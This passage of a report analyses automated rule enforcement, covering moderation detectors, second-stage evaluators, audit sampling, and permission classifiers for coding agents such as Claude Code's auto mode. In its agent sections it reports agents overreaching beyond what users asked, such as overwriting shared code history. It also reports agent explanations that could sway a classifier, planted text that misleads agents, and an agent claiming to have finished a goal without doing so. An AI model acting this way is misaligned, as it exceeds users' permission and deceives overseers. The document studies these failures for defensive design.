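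The evidence for these designs varies. *If Agents Were Angels* reports an evaluation with several models that measured both the forbidden effects and how much useful work the agents completed. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single policy system for all of a company's agents, with a plan for testing it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes making human review a central service so that every agent follows the same escalation rules.

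Cheng and Cheng also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the company may be able to automate those decisions. Doing so without a separate check is risky. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands, so a long run of approvals may only show that reviewers weren't reading what they approved.

### Three ways to write a rule

A company can write its rules as fixed code, write them in ordinary language for a model to read at each decision, or train a classifier on cases that people have already decided.

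| | Fixed code | Policy text | Learned from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Edit and release the code | Edit the text | Label new cases and retrain |
| Testing the change | Run it on past cases | Compare decisions under old and new wording, then check the differences | Compare with newly labelled cases |
| Typical failure | The rule relies on a missing or misleading fact | The model misreads or ignores the text | The classifier repeats old decisions |

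**Fixed code** suits a rule such as "hold any transfer above $10,000 to a new recipient". A programmer can change the amount in a minute, and the code always produces the same result from the same facts. Engineers can run it on past transfers to see which ones it would hold, or analyse the rules before deployment, as *AgentCap* does. But code can't determine whether a woman is reporting abuse unless a person or model supplies that fact. It also applies any bad assumption written into it, as Robodebt did when it averaged people's income.

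Writing a policy as text lets the people who understand the rules change them without a programmer. OpenAI released two models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which interpret a developer's policy each time they classify something (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Because the policies are documents, companies can share them. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of policies for teenagers' safety that developers can use as prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*).

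A model may ignore the policy it is given and rely on its general idea of hate speech. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to prevent this by training a small model on contradictory policies. One policy might ban subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. The right answer for the same post then depends on the policy, so the model can be right under both only by using the one it was given.

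They also developed a way to find ambiguous wording before it causes trouble:

1. A person writes the policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labelling system judges the same posts under both versions.
3. People look only at the posts where the two sets of labels differ, and clarify the wording that caused the difference.
4. They repeat this until the labels agree at an F1 of more than 0.9.

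F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only if both are. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' own hate speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 and the much larger GPT-4o had 0.87. On a public test, both scored 0.84. CoPE takes less than a fifth of a second per post on one data-centre chip. But it scored only 0.73 on harassment. Its developers also built most of the test sets themselves, and several of them work for the company behind CoPE.

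OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was 46.3 percent accurate when it had to apply several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy, so the score understates its accuracy on individual policies. A model that was right 90 percent of the time on each of seven independent policies would score 48 percent. OpenAI's larger reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2 percent.

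Performance also varies by policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model whose F1 was 0.72 on a game policy and 1.00 on a language-learning policy. When the model reasoned before answering, its F1 rose to 0.83 on the game policy but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film policy. A good average score therefore does not show that a model will apply a particular company's policy well.

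Long policies are expensive to apply with a model. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Meta's text is roughly 35,000 tokens, so at the earlier price of $5 per million tokens, processing the policy would cost about 17.5 cents per post, or $175,000 a day for the million posts in the running example. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, but the cost would still be high. OpenAI describes using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own policy-reading model assesses. If the platform sent the model only its 19,425 flagged posts, the cost would be about $3,400 a day.

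**Learned rules** can be more accurate. According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. But at $2 for a 3-minute review, 20,000 labels cost $40,000 and take 1,000 hours, and a policy change can make many of them wrong. A test that uses the old labels would then give the classifier a higher score for following the old policy.

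Majumdar and colleagues found that this kind of training is hard to override. Llama-guard, a model trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on their random Bluesky posts. When they gave it Bluesky's policy, its F1 rose only to 0.24, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, a model trained to accept different policies, also did worse than its general counterpart, because it flagged about a third of the random posts.

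Agents' permissions can also be learned. *AgentGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that may search the internet only after it has listed and read files. Learning such rules saves someone from writing out every allowed sequence of actions, but the learned rules may block a harmless task that nobody performed during training.

A company can also use past decisions to guide a model without retraining it, by including them in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues compared this with giving the model Bluesky's written policy. The best model had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with ten typical examples for each label, far above the 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. The sample had only about 27 harmful posts, so the two prompts performed effectively the same. But using examples cost about three times as much as using the policy with the leading models, and made one open model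 about six and a half times slower. Choosing the examples most similar to each new post worked worse than using typical ones, because the models then flagged too much.

### Twenty-eight rules for coding agents

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) describes his product, which checks what coding agents are about to do. A model estimates the probability that an action fits each rule, such as "permanently deletes data", and ordinary code turns these estimates into allow, block or ask the user. The model's instructions include "Do not decide allow, ask, or deny". By default, the product blocks permanent deletion but asks before a deployment to customers, and a user can change either setting without changing the model. The paper also tests how much it helps to include examples in the policy text.

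The November 2026 study used 2,643 invented actions, labelled against 28 rules. Most of the models it tested were decision models, a type that first appeared in September 2026 and returns probabilities without writing text. In the main comparison, 23 models judged actions against the 23 rules that block or ask, once with a one-sentence definition of each rule and once with examples and counterexamples added.

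The rule on discarding unsaved work shows the difference. Its definition covers actions that discard "uncommitted local changes" with a hard reset or one of a few other commands. The longer version adds that a hard reset counts even as part of a chain of commands. It excludes dry runs that only list the files they would delete, and commands that set the changes aside for later.

The additions raised every model's recall, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. They also reduced false positives on 21 of the 23 models. Unlike a change of threshold, a clearer rule can reduce both kinds of error at once. These are the results for six of the models:

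| Model | Recall | Harmless actions interrupted | Median response with examples | Cost per 1,000 actions with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% → 98.2% | 30.6% → 4.8% | 0.12 seconds | $0.46 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0% → 98.5% | 21.8% → 11.5% | 0.19 seconds | $1.40 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% → 98.6% | 11.5% → 6.3% | 2.35 seconds | $0.22 |
| Fastino GLiDE | 87.3% → 98.4% | 20.2% → 4.8% | 1.42 seconds | $5.24 |
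| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% → 92.5% | 11.9% → 16.3% | 1.39 seconds | $2.03 |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% → 80.1% | 12.3% → 11.1% | 2.57 seconds | $1.11 |

Small error rates can add up to frequent interruptions when a system checks many rules. With definitions alone, Jev's false positive rate was 2.49 percent per rule. If each of 23 rules independently raised false alarms at that rate, 44 percent of harmless actions would trigger at least one. The actual figure was 30.6 percent (77 of 252 actions) because the errors tended to fall on the same actions. With examples, it was 4.8 percent (12 of 252).

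At these rates, an agent that took 200 harmless actions in a session would interrupt its user about 61 times with definitions alone and about 10 times with examples. Real sessions may have fewer interruptions, because the test deliberately included harmless actions that looked dangerous. But even ten needless prompts could lead a user to approve actions without reading the prompts.

The strong models did more than match words in the examples. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, the recall of the ten strongest models he tested changed by no more than half a point. Three strong models also kept almost all of the gain when he rewrote the examples as ordinary paragraphs. The extra information about where each rule stops applying seems to have mattered more than its format. On 16 new scenarios, examples improved recall on 22 of the 23 models, though Jev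 reached only 95.6 percent.

Part of the gain comes from how Beno defined a correct answer. Other models labelled the actions, using a rulebook that drew the same detailed boundaries as the examples. A model that saw only the short definition could lose points for a reasonable reading of it. Some of the "errors" therefore came from unclear instructions, but the result still has some use, because a company also wants its model to follow the boundaries it has in mind.

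The actions were also synthetic, and the study did not test whether an attacker could fool the models. When Beno cut off actions longer than 16 kilobytes, ten models that had caught every hazard in the full versions caught only 65.2 percent. There were just 20 such actions, but the models can't detect a dangerous command they never receive. A policy layer should treat a cut-off action as missing evidence rather than a low score.

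### Changing rules without losing track of them

However a company writes its rules, the detector should not be able to act alone. The surest safeguard is to give it no permission to delete posts or block payments. Only the enforcement point has that permission, and it acts only when the policy layer returns a decision that cites a rule.

When rules conflict, their order determines which one applies, so the company has to set that order in advance. When a newspaper quotes a threat, the invented policy above removes the report if rule 1 covers quoted threats, because rule 1 comes before the news exception. Swapping the two rules would keep the report up but would also protect a publisher that made its own threat in the same article.

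*MetaPermit* likewise gives earlier rules precedence. XACML lets policy writers choose how to resolve conflicts between rules, for example by having any refusal override every permission. *Agentao* (2026) combines the two ideas. It applies fixed safety checks before the ordinary rules and prevents broader permissions from overriding task-specific restrictions.

**Versions.** Each decision should carry a version number that covers everything that could change the answer, including the written rules, thresholds, prompt, examples and model. A different model may apply the same words more strictly, and even the same model may give different results over time. Beno sent identical requests to two of the services two weeks apart, and their recall differed by 2.5 to 3.8 points.

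**Replay.** That kind of drift also affects how a company can reconstruct an old decision. If it saved only the post, it has to run the detector again and may get a different score. If it also saved the score, the evidence, the context and the policy version, it can rerun the fixed rules and get the same answer. The evidence has to be a copy from the time of the decision, because the man may have since deleted the message that explained his neighbour's post. But these copies contain personal data, which the company must protect and eventually delete.

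Saved cases can also show what a new rule would have done. In the replay of 271,035 human decisions described in the previous section, a rule for skipping review of translations gave a different result from the human decision in about 63 percent of the cases it skipped. A company that had tried that rule first on live articles would have published the awkward translations.

**Shadow running.** A new rule should then run for a while on live cases without taking effect, so the company can compare its decisions with the current rule's. Suppose the platform currently removes posts that quote slurs, and the new rule 4 would keep 600 of them up each day. A reviewer spends five hours checking 100 of the 600 and finds that 8 are harassment. The new rule would therefore keep up about 552 harmless posts and 48 harmful ones a day.

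With the costs from the previous section ($100 for a harmful post left up and $20 for a wrongful removal), the rule prevents about $11,000 of harm a day and causes $4,800. It is worth adopting as long as fewer than one in six (about 17 percent) of the posts it keeps up are harmful. A sample of 100 is small, but the true share of harmful posts is probably between 4 and 15 percent, which is below that limit.

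Shadow running is ordinary engineering practice, but there is little published evidence on how many bad rules it catches, and it misses some problems. People who want to post slurs have no reason to add quotation marks until the exception takes effect. Blocking an agent's action changes what it does next, so a shadow run shows which action the rule would have stopped but not what the agent would have tried instead. The company therefore needs to keep checking the rule after it takes effect and be able to restore the previous version quickly.

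### Cases that no rule foresees

A common objection to written rules is that they can't cover hard cases, because language changes and policy writers can't imagine every post. Adding more rules may not help. Majumdar and colleagues count 177 rules in Bluesky's policy, and one model never cited half of them when explaining its decisions on 1,000 posts. When the models disagreed, people who knew the policy often couldn't agree on which was right.

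Chakrabarti and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their training method works only for policies clear enough for people to apply consistently, and they acknowledge that very subjective rules may not qualify. They also leave out questions that the text of a post can't answer, such as whether a claim is true.

Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that large platforms mostly forbid front-line reviewers to use discretion, because hundreds of people using their own judgement would reach different results. Those reviewers already apply detailed written codes. The slower staff who can weigh a case on its merits see only a tiny fraction of the decisions, so the alternative to written rules is rarely careful judgement of every case.

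A policy also doesn't have to settle every case. Under Rule 5 of the invented policy, a person reviews any case the other rules don't settle. But a hard case can seem to fit an earlier rule. If an abuser quotes his own slur and claims to be the victim, Rule 4 would keep his post up and no reviewer would see it. Rules that grant exceptions therefore need random checks as much as rules that remove posts do.

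Hard cases can improve the policy if someone writes down how they were settled. Majumdar and colleagues compare written policies to civil law and past decisions to common law, and the rules in Beno's study contain some of both. But adding a single reviewer's decision to the policy as an example would turn one person's reading into the rule for everyone. Several people should judge the case separately first. If they disagree, the policy should keep sending such cases to a person until someone with the authority to change the rule decides what it should mean.

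## The evaluator: a second judgement before action

To apply rule 4 of the invented policy, the evaluator receives the flagged post, the surrounding conversation and the text of the rule. It returns one of three answers: the post meets the rule, it does not, or there is too little evidence to tell.

An evaluator can be slower and more expensive than a detector because it judges only flagged cases, 19,425 a day in the running example instead of 1,000,000. For the same reason, it can't find any of the 500 harmful posts that the detector missed. It will also throw out some true flags along with the false ones.

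### Cases that the evidence cannot settle

Suppose the man has deleted the message that his neighbour quoted. When the system loads the conversation, the message is missing, so it can't tell whether she reported what he wrote or made it up. An evaluator that can only answer yes or no still has to choose, and its answer will look the same in the log as an answer based on the full conversation. If it can answer that the evidence is insufficient, the policy layer can ask her for a screenshot or send the post to a reviewer.

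A score of 0.5 cannot replace this third answer, because it could mean either that the message is missing or that the message is there but people would disagree about it. More evidence helps only in the first case.

Models are poor at telling when they lack evidence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke platforms' public policies into 93 small rules and assembled 2,166 pairs of image and text to test them. Experts classed 918 pairs as decidable. In the other 1,248, a missing fact could change the outcome, such as whether the audience was children or the purpose was medical. Ten models then had to say which pairs were decidable. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers:

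| | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (the best model) | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 |

A coin toss would score about 50 on this mix of cases. Giving the models the relevant rules in a structured form raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Asking them to reason first helped even less.

The models also had trouble using the missing fact once they had it. When Lu and colleagues supplied different audiences and purposes for the same undecidable pair, the best model got every version right for only 35 percent of pairs, compared with 84 percent for the experts. Newer versions of the leading models may do better. The experts were trained for the task, so a hurried reviewer would probably score lower.

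An evaluator often has to find the missing evidence itself. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave eight models moderation, refund and Wikipedia cases in which the decisive evidence was not on the first page but elsewhere, for example in a customer's order history. The models often opened relevant pages but missed the fact that mattered, and in 12.6 percent of runs their written reasons contained invented facts. On the Reddit moderation cases, one model scored 77 percent for its decisions but only 30 percent for its reasoning. An evaluator's explanation is therefore weak evidence that it checked anything. A log of the pages it opened is better evidence, though it can't show that the evaluator used what was on them.

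The platform also needs a rule for cases that remain unresolved. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a standard for evaluating software agents before release, with the principle "Unknown is not pass". Under this standard, a model's judgement alone can send an agent to human review but can never block its release. Bousetouane is affiliated with a vendor, ProofAgent.ai, and the paper specifies the standard but gives no evidence that it improves decisions.

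The first principle works for a platform too, since otherwise "insufficient evidence" will become "allow" by default. The second would require a person to approve every removal that rests on a model's judgement, which costs too much for ordinary posts but may be reasonable for closing an account. Either way, someone should count how often the evaluator gives the third answer, because an evaluator that always gave it would make no mistakes but would be useless. If it gave that answer for one flagged post in ten, reviewers would receive 1,943 posts a day, which is work for 17 people.

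### A coding agent's two-stage check

Anthropic launched Claude Code's auto mode on 24 March 2026, as the programmer Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from the same year, explains how an action passes through it:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
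2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The action goes ahead if the second stage clears it.

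Anthropic writes most of the classifier's instructions as a fixed template, which covers how to work out what a command would really do and what counts as the user's permission. Customers can set their own policy in the template's three slots: which places to trust, what to block and what to exempt. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in and has more than twenty blocking rules. It checks those rules first, then the exemptions, and then whether the user authorised the action.

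Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary actions, on real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and on invented attempts to send data outside. The last row of the table follows from the two above it:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
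| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| First-stage flags that the second stage keeps | 5% | 89% | 96% |

The second stage keeps about 5 percent of the first stage's false alarms (0.4 of every 8.5) and 89 percent of its true alarms. The 89 percent comes from dividing the 83 percent of overreaching actions that both stages together catch by the 93.4 percent that the first stage catches.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would block 93 dangerous actions and about 8,490 harmless ones. Both stages together would block 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones. The second stage thus prevents roughly 800 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it lets through. A needless block usually just makes the agent look for another way to do the task, while one dangerous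 action could delete a company's database. Judged only by those harms, the first stage alone might be better. But it would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and users who found that intolerable might switch off the classifier.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the program shuts down. With both stages, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 false alarms, compared with about 235 for the first stage alone. The limit matters because each retry gives the classifier another chance to miss a dangerous action. If it missed each attempt independently 17 percent of the time, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43 percent of the time. The real figure should be lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of an action will usually block the next.

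### How far to trust the 17 percent

The miss rate comes from only 52 actions, nine of which the classifier let through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The first-stage figure of 6.6 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The 89 percent in the table is therefore rough. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

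The miss rate can be much higher when users are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the unsafe actions, and the classifier missed 70 percent of those that reached it, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Most requests are probably clearer than these, so neither figure is a miss rate for everyday use.

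Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It now refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, and checks the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. In tests with synthetic harmful actions by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns that this is not the rate for real traffic, and its August post gives no new figure for real overreach. The company still advises people to review important changes to production systems themselves.

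If the second stage's rates held for the platform in the running example, an evaluator would cut the 19,425 daily flags to about 4,700, of which 85 percent would be harmful. It would also release 500 harmful posts that the detector had caught, doubling the number missed. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, the evaluator is worthwhile because, at the earlier costs, it avoids about $284,000 a day in wrongful removals and adds $50,000 in missed harm. But if accurate reviewers already check every flag, it saves only about $29,000 a day in reviewers' time and still adds $50,000 in missed harm. In that case, the platform should keep sending reviewers the posts that the evaluator would release.

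### What the evaluator should see

The permission classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to the wrong decision. For example, an agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, since files and web pages can contain text written to mislead the agent.

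The classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, so if the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying the alternatives. The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it also saw the agent's text and the results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

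Other evaluators have to rely on the agent's account. Claude Code, for example, uses a separate evaluator to decide whether the agent has reached a goal, and this evaluator doesn't run commands or open files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore recommends goals such as passing a particular set of tests, because the test results appear in the conversation. An agent could satisfy a goal such as "Finish the project" just by claiming to have finished.

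Observing what an action does can avoid both problems. It also reveals what a script does when the command only names the script. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) run each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, list what changed, and give the list to a model that approves or reverses the command. They tested this method on pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where only one task in each pair did damage.

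Without the list, the model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks, and 17.6 percent of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. With it, those figures fell to 1.0 and 7.8 percent. Having a model predict the effects instead also reduced harm, but the share of harmless tasks blocked stayed at 61.8 percent. The list made little difference to cost or waiting time. However, this method works only for actions that the system can undo, such as a change to a database, and not for a sent email or a completed bank transfer.

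### When two checks make the same mistakes

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless posts, and an evaluator would wrongly flag 10 percent of the same posts if it judged them all. The platform removes only posts that both flag. If their errors are unrelated, it wrongly removes 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, of harmless posts. If they always make the same errors, it wrongly removes 10 percent, and the evaluator prevents no mistakes. Testing each one separately would show the same 10 percent error rate in both cases, so the platform has to test them together.

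The chance of missing a harmful case depends on whether both checks must agree to block it. If they must, as in Anthropic's two stages, a harmful case gets through when either check misses it. If either check can block alone, a harmful case gets through only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either one is enough to block a harmless case.

For two checks with the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong about a case is:

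P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for models choosing the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, if two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time, the second repeats about 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, so both are wrong in 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were unrelated.

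Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues calculate that n judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main test used five smaller models with two kinds of prompt each. The average correlation was 0.21, so those ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These figures measure how much statistical evidence the votes contain, not how accurate a majority vote would be.

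Buying the evaluator from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. The leading models' errors overlapped little with those of the small models, but the small models were much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models did better than the three leading models on one set of questions and worse on another.

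Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested something closer to a detector followed by an evaluator. Jev, one of the fast decision models from Beno's study, and three slower language models marked the same work against the same criteria. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96 percent of the slower models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a slower model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. Some of the shared errors may come from the human marks, since raters can follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. The arrangement still saved money, because the slower models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

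Anthropic's second stage uses the same model and material as the first, yet it clears 95 percent of the false alarms. It can do so because Anthropic told the first stage to block when in doubt, so many of the false alarms come from caution and disappear when the model reasons. Reasoning helps less with mistakes that the model also makes when it thinks carefully. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The agent had presumably misread the request in the same way as the classifier, and both were Anthropic's models.

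People's mistakes are not fully independent of the models' mistakes either, since Anthropic's testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on those it blocked. A second check is more likely to catch a mistake if it uses different evidence, such as the list of changed files in Wu and colleagues' test or the payslips that Robodebt did not use. The platform can measure how far the detector's and evaluator's mistakes overlap by having people decide a few hundred flagged posts and counting how many of the detector's wrong flags the evaluator repeats. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of trusted answers.

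### Which cases suit a model and which suit a person

A model suits cases where the rule is clear, the model already has the evidence and the decision must be quick. The evaluator in Wu and colleagues' test typically answered in about three seconds, so a coding agent can wait for it at every command. A model also suits flagged posts that are plainly harmful.

People are better placed to notice that a fact is missing and get it. A reviewer can phone a customer, or ask a colleague what a word means in a dialect. The gap between 64.5 and 88.9 in Lu and colleagues' test is a reason to have trained people with enough time review the cases that depend on an unstated purpose or audience.

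Sometimes the user is useful for what she knows rather than how well she judges. Only she knows whether "clean up old branches" meant the copies on her own computer or the ones her colleagues share. Asking her, "Should I also delete the shared branches?" is more useful than asking her to approve a line of code, because that is the question the classifier gets wrong most often. It also takes far fewer prompts than having her approve every command. This works only if the evaluator recognises when her consent is unclear, which is another case of insufficient evidence.

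When a mistake would be very serious, a company can use both a person and a model, with the person judging the case before she sees the model's answer. The second judgement is then worth the extra effort even if it only occasionally differs from the first.

### Who checks the evaluator

One objection is that an evaluator only moves the problem. If the detector needs a check, so does the evaluator, and so does whatever checks the evaluator.

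Each extra check of the same kind achieves less than the one before. If three leading models are worth only 1.4 independent judges, a fourth will add very little. It is usually better to spend the money on measuring how often the existing evaluator is wrong, by testing it on cases that people have decided carefully. An evaluator is easier to test this way than a whole moderation system, because it answers a narrow question, such as whether the author is reporting abuse.

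This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people who settle the test cases also make mistakes and disagree. The chain of checks ends with whoever has the authority to change the rule, and that person may decide unwisely, but others can dispute the decision.

Having several layers may also make it easier for everyone to rely on someone else. The engineers who run the detector may accept more false alarms because the evaluator will remove them. The evaluator's owners may accept more doubtful cases because a reviewer will see them, and the reviewer may approve those cases because two systems have already agreed. Anthropic deliberately makes its first stage overcautious for a similar reason, but it designed both stages and measured the result of the whole process. The risk is greater when separate teams or companies own the layers and each measures only its own layer.

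Delegation can also obscure what the user permitted. When one software agent delegates part of a task to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything it asks for appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the work, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the second agent reports back, but at that point it can only add a warning.

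A record of who made each decision makes it harder to shift blame. Under Bousetouane's standard, every finding records whether code, a model or a person decided it and which evidence it used. Without such a record, a customer and a vendor could blame each other if a classifier allowed a coding agent to copy confidential files to an online storage site. The customer's policy was at fault if it listed that site as trusted, but the vendor should be held responsible if the classifier misread the user's request.

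But a record that a model made the decision doesn't identify anyone who will answer for it. The company still has to name a person responsible for the error rate of the whole process, from the first flag to the final action. That person needs the authority to change any layer or switch it off. The reviewer at the end of the chain usually lacks that authority, so she should answer only for what she could see and change.

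## Checking decisions afterwards: audits, test cases and appeals

The person responsible for the error rate of the whole process first has to find out what it is. The platform's log records what the software did with each of a million posts a day, but not whether it was right. A small staff can estimate the error rate by reviewing a sample of the decisions again. They can also insert test cases with known answers and study the decisions that users dispute.

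### What a small sample can show

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of yesterday's automatic removals at random, judges each one again and finds no mistakes. If 1 percent of all the removals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. She can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 1 percent of the removals were wrong.

Under the statistical rule of three, if n random cases contain no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 3,000 cases without an error, the limit is 0.1 percent.

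Usually the auditor finds some errors and wants to estimate how common they are. The number of cases she needs is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the error rate she expects, d is the margin she will accept on either side, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. To estimate an error rate of 2 percent to within half a point, she needs 3,012 cases. At 3 minutes each, they take about 150 hours to review, or one day's work for 25 reviewers. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

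The precision of the result hardly depends on the size of the system. A sample of 3,000 gives about as precise a figure for ten million removals as for one million, so a few people can check a system they could never review in full. But that figure is an average across the whole system. To get an equally precise figure for each of the EU's 24 official languages, the platform would need to review about 72,000 cases, which would take about 3,600 hours.

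The auditor's own mistakes can distort the result more than chance does. Suppose 2 percent of removals are wrong, and she also misjudges 2 percent of the cases she checks. She will report an error rate of 3.9 percent, because she will mark about as many correct removals as wrong as there are wrong removals. A larger sample won't fix this. Having two auditors judge each case separately, and a third settle disagreements, will remove much of the problem, but not the mistakes they share.

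A sample can also miss a short failure. The bug that more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025 lasted only a very small part of the quarter. An auditor who spread 3,000 cases evenly over a quarter would check about 33 a day. At an error rate of 2 percent, she would find fewer than one mistake a day on average, so a day with twice as many would not stand out. A sudden jump in removals or appeals is more likely to reveal such a fault.

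### Looking for misses

Everything so far concerns posts that the platform removed. The 500 harmful posts that the detector missed are about one in 2,000 of the 980,575 posts it did not flag. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged posts contains 1.5 harmful posts on average, and 22 percent of such samples contain none.

Each harmful post in the sample represents about 327 in the whole, so the estimate depends heavily on luck. An auditor will estimate the detector's recall at 100 percent if she finds none, 93 percent if she finds one, and 87 percent if she finds two. To estimate the number of misses to within about a fifth, she needs a sample containing around 100 of them, which means judging some 196,000 posts over 9,800 hours.

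False alarms are a further problem. If she wrongly calls 0.5 percent of harmless posts harmful, her sample of 3,000 will produce about 15 false alarms and one or two posts that really are harmful. Somebody therefore has to check every post she reports. She will also overlook some harmful posts, because people often miss what they rarely see.

The detector's scores can make the search much cheaper. A post that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one that scored close to zero, so the auditor can take more of her sample from the higher scores. In this invented example, 450 of the 500 misses are among the 50,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores:

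| | Highest scores | All other unflagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50,000 | 930,575 |
| Harmful posts | 450 | 50 |
| Posts sampled | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts expected in the sample | 18 | 0.05 |
| Posts that each sampled post stands for | 25 | 931 |

With the same 3,000 reviews, she can now expect to find 18 harmful posts instead of one or two. But she has to reweight the result, since she deliberately looked where harm was more common. If she applied the rate of 18 in 3,000 to all unflagged posts, she would estimate 5,883 misses, almost twelve times the true number. Each harmful post she finds stands for 25 posts, so her estimate is 18 × 25 = 450.

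This estimate is still weak for low-scoring posts. She found nothing harmful in a sample of 1,000, so by the rule of three up to 0.3 percent of all low-scoring posts could be harmful, or about 2,800. Her sample measures harmful posts that scored just below the detector's threshold fairly well, but it can't rule out a large number of harmful posts with low scores. To look for those, she needs a source that does not depend on the score, such as users' reports or a detector built on different evidence.

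### Planted test cases

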